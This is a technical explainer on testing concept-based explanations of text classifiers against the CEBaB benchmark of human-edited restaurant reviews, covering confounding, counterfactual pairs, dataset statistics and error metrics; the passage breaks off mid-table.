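# Testing concept-based explanations against human-written counterfactuals

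## Why test explanations against rewritten texts?

A concept-based explanation estimates how much a human-understandable property of a text, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, affected a machine-learning model's prediction about that text. Different methods can give very different estimates for the same model. One way to check them is to rewrite the review so that only the food changes, run the model on both versions, and compare the change in output with each method's estimate. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) applied this check to restaurant reviews that paid crowdworkers had rewritten, and most later work on the question starts from its benchmark.

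The models in these tests are mostly text classifiers, which take in a text and return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, called classes. If the task is to guess the star rating of a review, the output might be 0.02 for one star, 0.05 for two, 0.13 for three, 0.45 for four and 0.35 for five. People usually look only at the most probable class, four stars here, but a change in the text can shift the probabilities a lot without changing which class is most probable, so the tests use all the probabilities. The classifier under study is called the explained model, and the procedure that estimates a concept's effect on it is called the explanation method.

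### Words and concepts

Most explanations of text classifiers score single words. A word-level method may measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in the numbers that encode a word, fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, or use the weights the network assigns to words (its attention). The result is usually a highlighted text. In "The soup was cold and the waiter shrugged", the highlights would probably fall on "cold" and "shrugged", and the reader would have to work out that "cold" counts against the food and "shrugged" against the service. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) adds that highlights don't show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

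A concept-based explanation uses a short list of properties that people chose in advance, each with a few possible values. For example, a review's opinion of the food can be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means the review does not mention the food. An explanation for one review might be that changing its opinion of the food from positive to negative would have lowered the model's probability of five stars by 0.30.

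A concept is more than the words that usually express it, which makes it hard to manipulate. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about a politician. If the politician's name is deleted, a classifier trained to recognise whom the article is about will probably still get it right from the rest of the text. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes the trade-off for images. An image has millions of pixels and only a few concepts, but a pixel is easy to change, while adding a bicycle takes more than setting one number.

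In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) regard concept-based methods as particularly relevant for decision-makers and end users, because these methods condense a long text into terms that people already think in. This argument is about readability, and a readable explanation can still be wrong.

### When good food and good service go together

The obvious way to estimate the effect of food is to collect reviews that praise it and reviews that complain about it, run the classifier on both groups, and compare the average outputs. Suppose there are 100 reviews, and the classifier returns the probability that a review is positive. The numbers are invented:

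| | Service good | Service bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Food good** | 40 reviews, probability 0.9 | 10 reviews, probability 0.1 |
| **Food bad** | 10 reviews, probability 0.9 | 40 reviews, probability 0.1 |

This classifier responds only to service, so food makes no difference within either column. Yet the 50 reviews with good food average (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.74, and the 50 with bad food average 0.26. Comparing these averages would suggest that food has an effect of 0.48. Collecting more reviews does not help, because the gap arises from good food usually coming with good service in these reviews.

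Comparing averages can also rank concepts wrongly. Suppose that a quiet room actually raised the probability by 0.1, and that quiet rooms were spread evenly over the four cells. The comparison would then rank food far above noise, even though noise has a small effect and food has none. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) gives a general proof of this weakness. For any process that generates the data, there is a small modification of the process, a model and a pair of concept changes for which a non-causal explanation method ranks the two changes in the wrong order.

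Good food and good service may go together because a capable owner hires both good cooks and good waiters. The owner is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the concept under study and the text or the outcome. A causal graph shows this by drawing a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from the owner to the food and the service, from the food and the service to the review, and from the review to the classifier's output. The spurious 0.48 in the example comes from the path that leads from the food back to the owner and then through the service to the review. Goyal and colleagues point out that the last arrow differs from the rest, because anyone who has the classifier knows exactly how it turns a text into an output, whereas nobody can fully explain how an evening in a restaurant becomes a review.

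A slow waiter can let the soup go cold, so the graph also needs an arrow from service to food. Service then affects the review both directly and through the food. This makes food a mediator, meaning a variable through which the concept under study exerts part of its effect. In the same graph, service is a confounder if we instead study the effect of food, because it influences both the food and the review.

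Removing the confounding requires an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of street photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Selecting the photographs without cars doesn't show whether a bicycle detector depends on cars, because most of those photographs will also lack bicycles. Editing the cars out of photographs that contain both is an intervention, and if the detector's output doesn't change, cars had no effect on it.

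They also measured how large the error can be. They drew images of a single bar, horizontal or vertical and red or green, and trained a small network to tell the orientation. In one training set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Because they controlled the drawing, they could change the colour of any bar and nothing else, and the true average effect of colour on the network was 0.00. Comparing the average output for red and green bars gave 0.21. TCAV, a method that represents a concept as a direction inside the network, gave 0.76. TCAV's score is not a difference in probabilities, so what matters here is its distance from zero. A gap close to 0.21 is expected even if colour doesn't matter to the network. With equal numbers of each orientation, 60% of red bars are horizontal against 40% of green ones, so any network that gets the orientation right will show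 a gap of about 0.2.

### Two things called counterfactual

Intervening on one concept in a text yields a counterfactual, which is the text as it would have been if that concept had taken another value and everything else had stayed equal. For example, a writer who changes the quality of the service in a restaurant review keeps the complaints about the music. The difference between the model's outputs on the two texts is the reference effect, and the explanation method's estimate should come close to it. When the concept affects the output partly through other concepts, called mediators, the writer has to decide whether to change those too. If the writer makes the waiter prompt but leaves the soup cold, the comparison leaves out the part of the effect of service that comes through the food.

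Anyone who has the classifier can run it on any text, but the counterfactual text is missing. A diner who enjoyed the meal wrote one review, and the review that the same diner would have written after a bad meal does not exist. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) identifies this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, which remains even though a neural network is a deterministic system that researchers can observe completely. A human rewriter approximates the missing text. Toker and colleagues object that the resulting reference effects are therefore also approximations, so they generate their own benchmark's texts from an explicit causal model.

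Much of the literature on explaining classifiers uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, to mean a minimally changed text that makes the classifier change its answer. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it as showing how the input would need to change for the prediction to be different. "Label-flipping counterfactual" is a clearer name. MiCE, a system built by Ross and colleagues, produces them. In one example, a model must say how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home, and it answers "by train" because the passage mentions meeting them at the train station. MiCE changes a few words so that the hosts meet them at home, on foot, and the answer becomes "on foot". To find such edits, the system blanks out the words that most influence the output, has a language model fill the gaps with the new answer as a target, and searches for the smallest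 share of words it can blank out and still change the answer. On film reviews, it flipped the label almost every time and altered about 17% of the words.

An edit of this kind always changes the prediction, because the search ends only when the prediction has changed. It may also change several concepts at once. For example, the easiest way to flip the prediction for a restaurant review may be to alter both the food and the service. CEBaB's counterfactuals are fixed before anyone runs the model, so the output may hardly change, in which case the concept had little effect on the output for that text.

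For measuring concept effects, it is an advantage that the texts are written without the model, because the same pair can test explanations of any classifier for the task. The survey warns that datasets of contrasting texts written without a model cannot be used to explain that model, which is right for label-flipping edits.

### Evaluation before 2022

Pairs of natural texts that differ in only one concept were rare, so researchers had to evaluate explanation methods in other ways. Feder and colleagues considered manual rewriting too slow and costly for large datasets, and they thought the text generators of 2020 usually couldn't change one concept while keeping the rest of the text the same.

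Abraham and colleagues found that earlier comparisons of explanation methods had generally only correlated the methods' scores with each other, with no true effect to check them against. Agreement is weak evidence when the methods share a flaw. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, and the network came to depend on colour, with a true effect of 0.58. The comparison of averages and TCAV both returned 1.00, so they agreed perfectly but overstated the effect.

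When researchers knew the true effect, they had usually constructed the data themselves. For one of their test sets, Feder and colleagues ran an automatic tagger over product and film reviews and deleted every adjective, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". They concede that the result is sometimes ungrammatical, and that deleting adjectives captures only part of the more abstract concept they wanted to study. They had no rule for changing a review's topic, since a new topic means a new text, so they could only check whether the estimated effects varied sensibly between product categories. Their other test set contains 33,738 sentences built from 42 templates. Swapping the name and pronouns turns a sentence about Sara being excited on her way to the gym into the same sentence about Dan. These pairs are exact, but Feder and colleagues call the sentences "still synthetic and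 somewhat unrealistic". Success on them does not show whether a method can handle a concept like food quality, which people express in many ways and mix with their other complaints.

Other evaluations used proxies for a true effect. One group of these, common for word-level and pixel-level explanations, deletes whatever the explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust the result. It is unclear how to delete a concept completely without disturbing others, and the damaged input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, where its behaviour is unpredictable. A fall in accuracy may then reflect the damage rather than the importance of what was deleted.

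Sanity checks are a more modest proxy. Goyal and colleagues proposed estimating the effect of the class label itself, which must matter, and of a random dummy concept, which cannot. They cautioned that passing does not make the other estimates correct. Even a test with a known average effect can miss errors on individual texts. A method that overshoots by 0.2 on half the texts and undershoots by 0.2 on the other half gets the average right but every text wrong. CEBaB's pairs allow a check on each text, using reviews that diners wrote and people edited.

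### Measuring faithfulness without counterfactuals

Kumar and Ahuja's own proposal, for image models, is a recent and careful example of evaluation without counterfactuals. They study methods that automatically discover concepts, as directions in the network's internal representation, and give each one an importance weight. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its weight, adds up the products to get a score for every class, and compares these scores with the model's real ones. The closer the match across all classes, the more faithful the explanation. To test the measure, they took a perfect explanation and replaced its importance weights with random ones. SURF's error on the class probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862, on a scale that ends at 1, while an older measure that ignores the weights still gave a perfect score. Of the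 seven methods they then compared on object classification, the best had an error of 0.195. However, SURF works only for a network's final layer and does not assess whether people can understand the concepts. It also involves no intervention on a concept. If it were applied to restaurant reviews, a single direction that responded to both good food and good service could rebuild the classifier's output very well, and the score would not show which of the two the classifier depends on.

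## What does CEBaB contain, and how was it made?

CEBaB contains 15,089 short restaurant reviews in English, along with several people's judgements of each one. Diners posted 2,299 of them on the booking site OpenTable in 2010, covering 1,084 restaurants in the United States. The other 12,790 are rewritten versions of these originals. According to the datasheet that Abraham and colleagues published with the data, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, did all the rewriting and judging between 31 January and 24 February 2022. The team hired 254 workers who had done good work on its earlier projects. Of these, 183 edited reviews, 174 labelled the opinions in them and 155 gave star ratings, so many did more than one job.

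The team did not try to cover cuisines or regions evenly. Of the original reviews, 1,076 are of Italian restaurants, and 1,207 are by diners who gave the restaurant two stars. Abraham and colleagues endorse using the data only for testing explanation methods and for experiments on sentiment analysis, which means judging from a text how much its writer liked something.

### From one review to nine

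The benchmark covers four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), and each can be positive, negative or unknown in a text. An editor received one original review and one goal, such as making the food negative, and wrote a counterfactual to meet it. When the goal was to make a concept unknown, the editor was instructed to hide the diner's opinion of it, which often meant cutting the remark.

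An "unknown" label means that the review doesn't express an opinion on that aspect, though the diner may well have had one. Abraham and colleagues give the example of a diner who complains that the restaurant had overbooked and ignored the reservation. The review doesn't mention the food or the decor, but on OpenTable the same diner rated the food 3 and the ambiance 1. Neither a person nor a classifier could recover those ratings from the text.

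To show how the editing works, Abraham and colleagues use an invented review that is shorter and tidier than the real ones: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the review has four stars. Each concept can move to two other values, which makes eight edits:

| Goal of the edit | Edited text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
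| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance unknown | Excellent lobster, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Service unknown | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |
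| Noise positive | Excellent lobster, decor, and music, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

In every row, the labels match the original's except for the one named in the goal. The real originals average between five and six edits, because some did not receive all eight.

The purpose of the editing is to obtain edit pairs. Each pair is two texts from the same original that differ in the label of only one concept. The lobster review forms a pair with each of its eight edits. The two edits for each concept also form a pair, even though no editor turned one into the other. For example, the version with the terrible lobster and the version without any lobster differ only in food, which is negative in one and unknown in the other. The nine texts therefore yield twelve pairs, three each for food, ambiance, service and noise.

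Some comparisons are only possible between two edits of the same review. The lobster review does not mention noise, so only its two noise edits can show what happens when noise goes from negative to positive. In the real data, 1,145 of the 1,613 noise pairs go from negative to positive.

Edits aimed at different concepts do not form a pair. The version with the terrible lobster has two stars and the version with the lousy decor has three, but they differ in both food and ambiance, so we can't attribute the one-star gap to either concept.

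The causal graph in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* has one variable for the diner's experience and another for the circumstances in which the diner wrote the review. An editor in 2022 had only the text of a stranger's review from 2010, so they had to guess both.

### What the workers labelled

After the editing, workers labelled individual aspects of the texts as positive, negative or "can't tell", which counts as unknown, with five workers per aspect. If at least three agreed, their answer became the label, and otherwise the aspect has no majority. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's assigned goal. In 642 cases, a worker had validated their own edit. Abraham and colleagues kept those workers' contributions because removing them changed the majority in only 24 cases.

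In a separate round, five workers then rated each text from one to five stars. In one pair from the data, the original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three workers labelled the food negative, one unknown and one positive, so the majority label is negative. An editor who had to make the food positive changed "average" to "above average", and all five workers then labelled it positive. The star ratings went from 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 to 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. The majority rating rose from two stars to three, but the average rose only from 2.4 to 2.8. The majority rule can therefore make a small change in opinion look like a full star, and in other cases it will hide a small change completely.

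The 99% figure covers only the aspect that the editor was supposed to change. An editor who made the food worse and the waiter ruder would still pass this check. The labels for the other aspects can catch such slips, but they are incomplete:

| Concept | Positive | Negative | Unknown | No majority | Texts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5,726 | 5,526 | 2,605 | 208 | 14,065 |
| Service | 4,045 | 4,098 | 3,877 | 178 | 12,198 |
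| Ambiance | 2,928 | 2,597 | 5,121 | 203 | 10,849 |
| Noise | 1,365 | 2,215 | 5,883 | 78 | 9,541 |

Four labels for every text would make 60,356 labels, but the table holds 46,653, or 77% of that. The overbooked restaurant's review, for example, has labels for service and noise but none for food or ambiance. Nobody labelled anything outside the four concepts, such as prices. People also write about some of the concepts much more often than others. Noise is unknown in 62% of the texts with a noise label, but food is unknown in only 19% of those with a food label.

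A majority of readers agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts. The most common rating is three stars, with 3,517 texts, whereas only 123 of the original diners had given three stars on OpenTable. Editing probably explains most of the difference, because a bad review edited to make the food better, or a good one edited to make the waiter rude, tends to end up in the middle. Abraham and colleagues take the 88% as a sign that the edits have systematic effects on overall sentiment. That seems too strong, since a majority shows only that readers agreed about one text, and measuring an edit's effect requires comparing the two texts of a pair.

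The remaining 12% have split votes, such as two for one star, two for two stars and one for three. A simplified version of the data, described in *Dataset Card for "CEBaB"*, uses the middle vote instead, which is two stars in this example. The middle vote always equals the majority when there is one, so this version gives every text a rating without changing any existing ones.

Abraham and colleagues also measured how much the editors changed. They counted the character differences between each edit and its original and divided by the length of the longer text, so 0 means identical and values near 1 mean almost entirely different. Cutting "and decor" from the lobster review removes 10 of its 45 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, which gives 0.22. Over all the edits, the distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77.

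The higher cluster shows that many edits are close to complete rewrites. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editors often had to make substantial changes to reach their goals. This is plausible when a review is mostly about the food and the editor has to hide the diner's opinion of it. But an editor who carelessly rewrote the whole review would also produce a distance of 0.77, so the distance doesn't show whether the changes were necessary.

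### How much each concept moves the star rating

The edit pairs can show how much each concept matters to human readers, without any model. For each pair, Abraham and colleagues looked up the two star ratings and subtracted one from the other. In the lobster example, going from the terrible lobster to the excellent one raises the rating from two stars to four, an effect of +2. Averaging over all pairs of the same type gives the following effects, in stars:

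| Change | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | +1.84 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.72 |
| Negative to unknown | +1.37 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.48 |
| Positive to unknown | −1.02 | −0.53 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Food affects the rating most, and changing it from negative to positive raises the rating nearly twice as much as the same change to service or ambiance. Removing a complaint raises the rating by more than removing praise lowers it, although for noise the two effects are almost equal.

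The average effects in the three rows don't add up. For a single review, the change from negative to unknown plus the change from unknown to positive must equal the change from negative to positive. For food, the two steps total 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39 stars, but the direct effect is 1.84, and the other three concepts show the same kind of gap. This happens because each number averages over a different collection of reviews. Food, for instance, has 898 pairs between negative and positive and 1,316 between negative and unknown. It is therefore risky to add the averages, or to read small differences between rows as facts about how people judge restaurants.

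The effects also depend on the rating scale. Abraham and colleagues repeated the calculation with only two classes. They counted one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and dropped the three-star reviews. Changing food from negative to positive then had an effect of 0.77, and the same change for noise had an effect of 0.08. Noise can lower a rating by a star but seldom turns a good review into a bad one, so food has almost ten times the effect of noise on the two-class scale, compared with about two and a half times on the five-star scale.

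These averages describe the workers who read the reviews, whereas an explanation method has to estimate effects on the model being explained. If a classifier ignored noise, the true effect of noise on its output would be zero, and an explanation that put it at 0.72 stars would be wrong even though it matched the human ratings. The averages don't describe the diners either, because a diner who had been served a bad meal might also have judged the waiter more harshly, while the editors had to leave what the review said about the service unchanged.

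### Training and test sets

Abraham and colleagues divided CEBaB into training, development and test sets, keeping each original review in the same set as all its edits. A random split would have put many originals in one set and their edits in another, so a classifier could have been tested on a review that differed by only one word from one it had learned from. The development set, used to check choices before the final test, has 1,673 texts, and the test set has 1,689.

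They also put a whole group in the training set if any text in it lacked a majority rating. Every text in the test set therefore has a rating that at least three of five readers agreed on. Explanation methods might do worse on more ambiguous texts, which the test set leaves out.

The same worker could write edits for both the training and the test set. If workers had recognisable styles, a classifier might learn something about them that helps it on the test set. Abraham and colleagues trained a language model to guess which of the five most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 27% of the time, against 16% for random guessing. On a score that counts each of the five workers equally, it got 0.16, against 0.15 for random guessing. A model of this kind, at least, can therefore detect only a weak trace of who wrote a text.

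The training data come in two versions. The inclusive version has all 11,728 texts, both originals and edits. The exclusive version has 1,755, one from each group. If the lobster review and its edits were in the training data, the inclusive version would have all nine texts and the exclusive version only one.

The difference matters because the inclusive set reveals much of what the benchmark is meant to test. A system that trains on both the excellent lobster with four stars and the terrible lobster with two can learn the effect of food directly from the pair. Including all the edits would also weaken the link between good food and good service that biases simple comparisons of averages, so a method designed to handle confounding would have less chance to show its advantage over one that ignores it.

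For this reason, Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive set, and none of the explanation methods they compared learned from the edit pairs. The method in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* learns from 19,684 training pairs that contain a human edit. Its scores, and those of any later method that uses the inclusive set, are therefore not directly comparable with the scores of methods that had no access to such pairs.

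Classifiers also predict ratings better after training on the inclusive set. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, improved from 0.70 to 0.73 on a test score that runs from 0 to 1 and weights all five star levels equally. An LSTM, an older type of network, improved from 0.60 to 0.68. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the pairs, because the inclusive set is also almost seven times as large.

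Even the exclusive set differs from ordinary reviews. Its 1,755 texts were chosen at random from groups that consist mostly of edits, so most of them are probably edits too. In an edited review, the value of one concept reflects the editor's goal instead of the diner's experience, so good food and good service should be less strongly correlated than they are on OpenTable. A method that ignores confounding may therefore look somewhat better on CEBaB than it would on unedited reviews.

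## How is the error of an explanation computed?

For each edit pair in CEBaB, the error of an explanation method is the distance between its estimate and the reference effect. The effect and the distance have several reasonable definitions, and the choice among them can affect which of two methods looks better.

### The effect on one text and on many

Abraham and colleagues begin with an ideal quantity, the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the model returns for a text x, and let u be the circumstances behind x, meaning the evening, the diner and the diner's opinions. The effect of changing a concept C from the value c to the value c′ is

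ICaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

Here "do" marks an intervention, and E is the average over all the texts X that could result. The formula needs an average because the same diner could describe the same bad meal in many ways, and the model might respond a little differently to each.

Since nobody can observe these texts, the empirical ICaCE replaces the average with the one text that an editor wrote, x′:

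empirical ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

The reference effect is easy to compute, but it depends on one person's wording. Even a method that estimated the ideal ICaCE perfectly would have some error on the benchmark, because the model's output on the editor's text will differ a little from its average output over all possible texts. The lowest achievable error is therefore probably above zero, and CEBaB's formulas don't show by how much.

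The causal concept effect, or CaCE, which Goyal and colleagues introduced, is the average effect over all texts:

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

Its empirical version is the mean of f(x′) − f(x) over all edit pairs with the same concept change. Abraham and colleagues computed it for BERT trained to predict star ratings. To express the result in stars, they used the model's most probable class for each text instead of all its probabilities. Changing food from negative to positive raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average and human readers' ratings by 1.84. The effects for BERT and readers were 1.42 and 0.98 for service, 1.27 and 0.93 for ambiance, and 0.75 and 0.72 for noise.

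Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The order of the four concepts is the same, but BERT responded noticeably more strongly to service and ambiance than the readers did.

The score for an explanation method is the ICaCE-Error. If m(x, c′) is the method's estimate for the text x and the new value c′, and there are n edit pairs, then

ICaCE-Error = (1/n) × Σ Dist( f(x′) − f(x), m(x, c′) )

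where Dist is some measure of distance and the sum runs over the pairs. A lower error is better.

The average also depends on how it weights the pairs. Food accounts for 3,505 of CEBaB's 9,768 edit pairs and noise for 1,613, so a plain average over pairs gives food more than twice the weight of noise. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* instead reports the mean over 24 concept changes, six for each concept, counting the two directions of a change separately. Toker and colleagues also average within each concept change before averaging across changes, so a rare change counts as much as a common one.

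### Why individual effects?

Abraham and colleagues distinguish three questions that someone might ask about a classifier and the quality of the food:

- How would the output for this particular review change if the food had been bad?
- How does bad food change the output on average, over all dining experiences?
- How large is the effect of food overall, whichever way it changes?

ICaCE measures the effect of changing a concept in a particular review, and CaCE measures the average effect across reviews. The absolute causal concept effect measures the overall size of a concept's effect by taking the average effect for each pair of values, dropping the signs and averaging again. Keeping the signs would make the effect of going from good food to bad cancel the effect of going from bad food to good.

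CEBaB defines an error measure for each of the three quantities but uses only the ICaCE-Error in its experiments. The reason it gives is that people mostly want to know why a model gave a certain output for an actual input, and an average over other people's reviews doesn't explain that.

The choice also makes the test harder, because a method that returns the correct average effect for every review still has an ICaCE-Error above zero whenever the effect varies between reviews.

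Individual effects also have a drawback, because odd wording in an edited text fully affects the reference effect for that text, while averaging over hundreds of pairs would smooth most of it out. Someone who only wants to know which concepts a model relies on in general might reasonably prefer the average.

### Three distances

Both the reference effect and the estimate are lists of numbers, with one number for each class, so we can treat them as vectors. The length of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a reference effect e and an estimate m, the three distances are

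L2 = ‖e − m‖

cosine = 1 − (e · m) / (‖e‖ × ‖m‖)

norm difference = | ‖e‖ − ‖m‖ |

where e · m is the sum of the products of matching entries. L2 measures how far apart the two vectors are. The cosine distance compares only their directions, and runs from 0 for the same direction through 1 for a right angle to 2 for opposite directions. The norm difference compares only their lengths.

Take a model that gives one review four stars, and suppose an editor then makes the food bad:

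| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Output on the edited text | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reference effect | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.37 | −0.18 |

The squared entries of the reference effect add up to 0.3018, so its length is 0.55. Consider three estimates of this effect. The first is half the reference effect, (0.10, 0.15, 0.025, −0.185, −0.09). The second is the reference effect with every sign reversed, which implies that bad food would improve the predicted rating. The third is all zeros, which implies that food has no effect.

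| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the effect | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| The opposite effect | 1.10 | 2 | 0 |
| No effect | 0.55 | undefined | 0.55 |

An estimate that is the exact opposite of the true effect gets a perfect score on norm difference, because it has the right length. A good norm difference is therefore no evidence that a method correctly identifies whether a concept helps or hurts.

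The half-sized estimate has a cosine distance of zero, as would an estimate a hundred times too small or too large. The cosine distance also gives equal weight to every text. If an edit hardly changes the output, the reference effect is a tiny vector whose direction may depend on accidents of wording, but an error in that direction counts as much as one on a text where the prediction fell by three stars.

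When an explanation estimates zero effect, the cosine distance formula divides zero by zero, so whoever implements the test has to choose a value. A distance of 1 counts the estimate as neither right nor wrong about the direction, while a distance of 0 would count it as perfect.

L2 depends on both direction and length, and the three distances are connected by a simple identity:

L2² = (norm difference)² + 2 × ‖e‖ × ‖m‖ × cosine

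The last term contains the length of the estimate, so a wrong direction adds little to L2 if the estimate is small. The opposite estimate has an L2 of 1.10. If the method divided it by ten, L2 would fall to 0.60, even though the direction would still be completely wrong. A method can therefore improve its L2 by making smaller estimates. L2 also can't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, since an estimate of twice the true effect would have an L2 of 0.55, the same as an estimate of no effect.

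None of the three distances accounts for the order of the star ratings. Suppose an edit moves a probability of 0.30 from four stars to three. One method estimates that the 0.30 moves to two stars, and another estimates that it moves to one. The first estimate is closer to the truth because two stars is nearer to three, but both estimates have an L2 distance of 0.42, a cosine distance of 0.5 and a norm difference of 0.

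Abraham and colleagues advise choosing a distance based on whether direction or size matters more for the intended use. Toker and colleagues instead use the mean of all three distances as their main error measure, which they call the error distance. In the example, it is 0.18 for the half-sized estimate and 1.03 for the opposite one. For the zero estimate, it is 0.70 if the undefined cosine counts as 1 and 0.37 if it counts as 0, so this convention can nearly double the error. The mean also counts an error that is only in size twice, in both L2 and the norm difference. It is convenient for ranking many methods, but the separate distances are needed to find out what a method gets wrong.

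### Comparing with a random guess and with no effect

An L2 of 0.80 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Abraham and colleagues included a random explainer, which draws two random lists of probabilities and returns the difference between them. These are its errors when the explained model is BERT:

| Number of classes | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
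| Three | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The random explainer's L2 error is about a third lower with two classes than with five, although its explanations are equally uninformative in both cases. L2 errors from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

The cosine distance of an estimate made from two random lists stays at about 1 on average. Swapping the lists reverses the estimate, so every estimate is as likely as its opposite, and the cosine distances of an estimate and its opposite always add up to 2. With two classes, whatever one class gains the other loses, so an effect can point only one of two ways. The cosine distance between two effects is then always 0 or 2, and an average of 1 means that the method got the direction right half of the time.

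A zero explainer, which always returns "no effect", would be another useful reference point, but Abraham and colleagues' results don't include one. Its L2 and norm difference both equal the average length of the reference effects, so they would show how much there was to explain.

On L2, the zero explainer is also the stricter of the two. Random estimates average to zero, so the differences between the reference effect and the random estimates average to the reference effect. The average length of a set of vectors is at least the length of their average, so the random explainer's expected L2 is at least as large as the zero explainer's for any reference effect. A method that beats random guessing on L2 may therefore still be worse than one that always estimates zero effect.

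On norm difference, however, the random explainer often beats the zero explainer. In the worked example, the zero estimate has a norm difference of 0.55, and a random estimate does better whenever its length is between 0 and 1.10. A method can beat the zero explainer on this metric just by returning vectors of a plausible length, so the random explainer is the harder baseline. A method should beat both before we conclude that its estimates contain information about the concept.

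### Putting concepts in the right order

All three distances assume that the estimate is on the same scale as the model's probabilities, or at least that its entries form a comparable vector. Many explanation methods return importance scores on a scale of their own, and their users often want only a ranking. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* proposes a condition for such cases and calls it order-faithfulness. Let S(C₁) be a method's score for one concept change and S(C₂) its score for another. The method is order-faithful if

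E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where E is now the average over datasets from the same source. The two changes may belong to different concepts, such as food and service, or to the same one. The paper presents this as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation. If a method ranks food above service and the model actually responds more to service, then the method has misdescribed how the model works.

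The paper then argues that methods that approximate counterfactuals meet the condition. Its proof treats the model's output as a single number. For each text, the method finds or writes an approximate counterfactual, and the model's output on it equals the output on the true counterfactual plus an error. The central assumption is that these errors average zero. Under this assumption, the average difference in output between the approximate texts has an expected value equal to the CaCE. If this holds for both concept changes, their expected scores are in the same order as their true effects.

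The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the errors average zero. Suppose that bad food truly lowers the model's output by 0.30 and bad service by 0.25, but a rewriter tends to describe bad food too mildly, so its edits lower the output by only 0.20. The errors for food then average 0.10, and the method ranks service above food however many texts it uses. Even when the errors do average zero, the guarantee applies to expected scores, so the order can be wrong on a small dataset when two effects are close.

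The paper's general proof against non-causal methods relies on a hidden variable. These methods use only the texts, the model's outputs and the concept's values. Suppose that changing food from negative to positive raises a model's output by 0.40, that the same change to service raises it by 0.30, and that a non-causal method correctly ranks food above service. Suppose also that a hidden variable, such as a bad cook, is present exactly when the food is negative. A second model adds 0.20 to the first model's output when the food is negative and subtracts 0.20 when the bad cook is on duty.

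In ordinary data, the two adjustments always cancel. The new model's outputs are identical to the old one's, and the method returns the same ranking. But an intervention on the food leaves the cook where he was. Changing the food from negative to positive now removes the added 0.20 without removing the subtraction, so the effect of food drops from 0.40 to 0.20, below that of service. (The printed proof has the two adjustments with their signs reversed, which would raise the effect of food. Swapping the signs repairs it.)

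The construction is contrived, since the model has to respond to an unrecorded variable that is perfectly correlated with the food. It proves that a method of this kind can't come with a guarantee, but a benchmark is needed to measure how often such a method ranks real concepts wrongly.

### From a condition to a score

The condition is either met or not, and it concerns average effects. Toker and colleagues turned it into a score for individual texts. For each text and pair of concept changes, they subtract one change's reference effect from the other's, do the same with the estimated effects, and compute the share of entries in which the two differences have the same sign. They then average this share over texts and pairs of concept changes. A perfect score is 1, and a random explainer would get about 0.5.

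For the same review as before, making the service bad instead of the food would change the model's output to (0.08, 0.22, 0.35, 0.27, 0.08). Method A returns importance points, (2, 3, 1, −4, −2) for food and (1, 1, 2, −3, −1) for service. Method B estimates changes in probability, (0.18, 0.25, 0.12, −0.35, −0.20) for food and (0.05, 0.13, 0.10, −0.20, −0.08) for service.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
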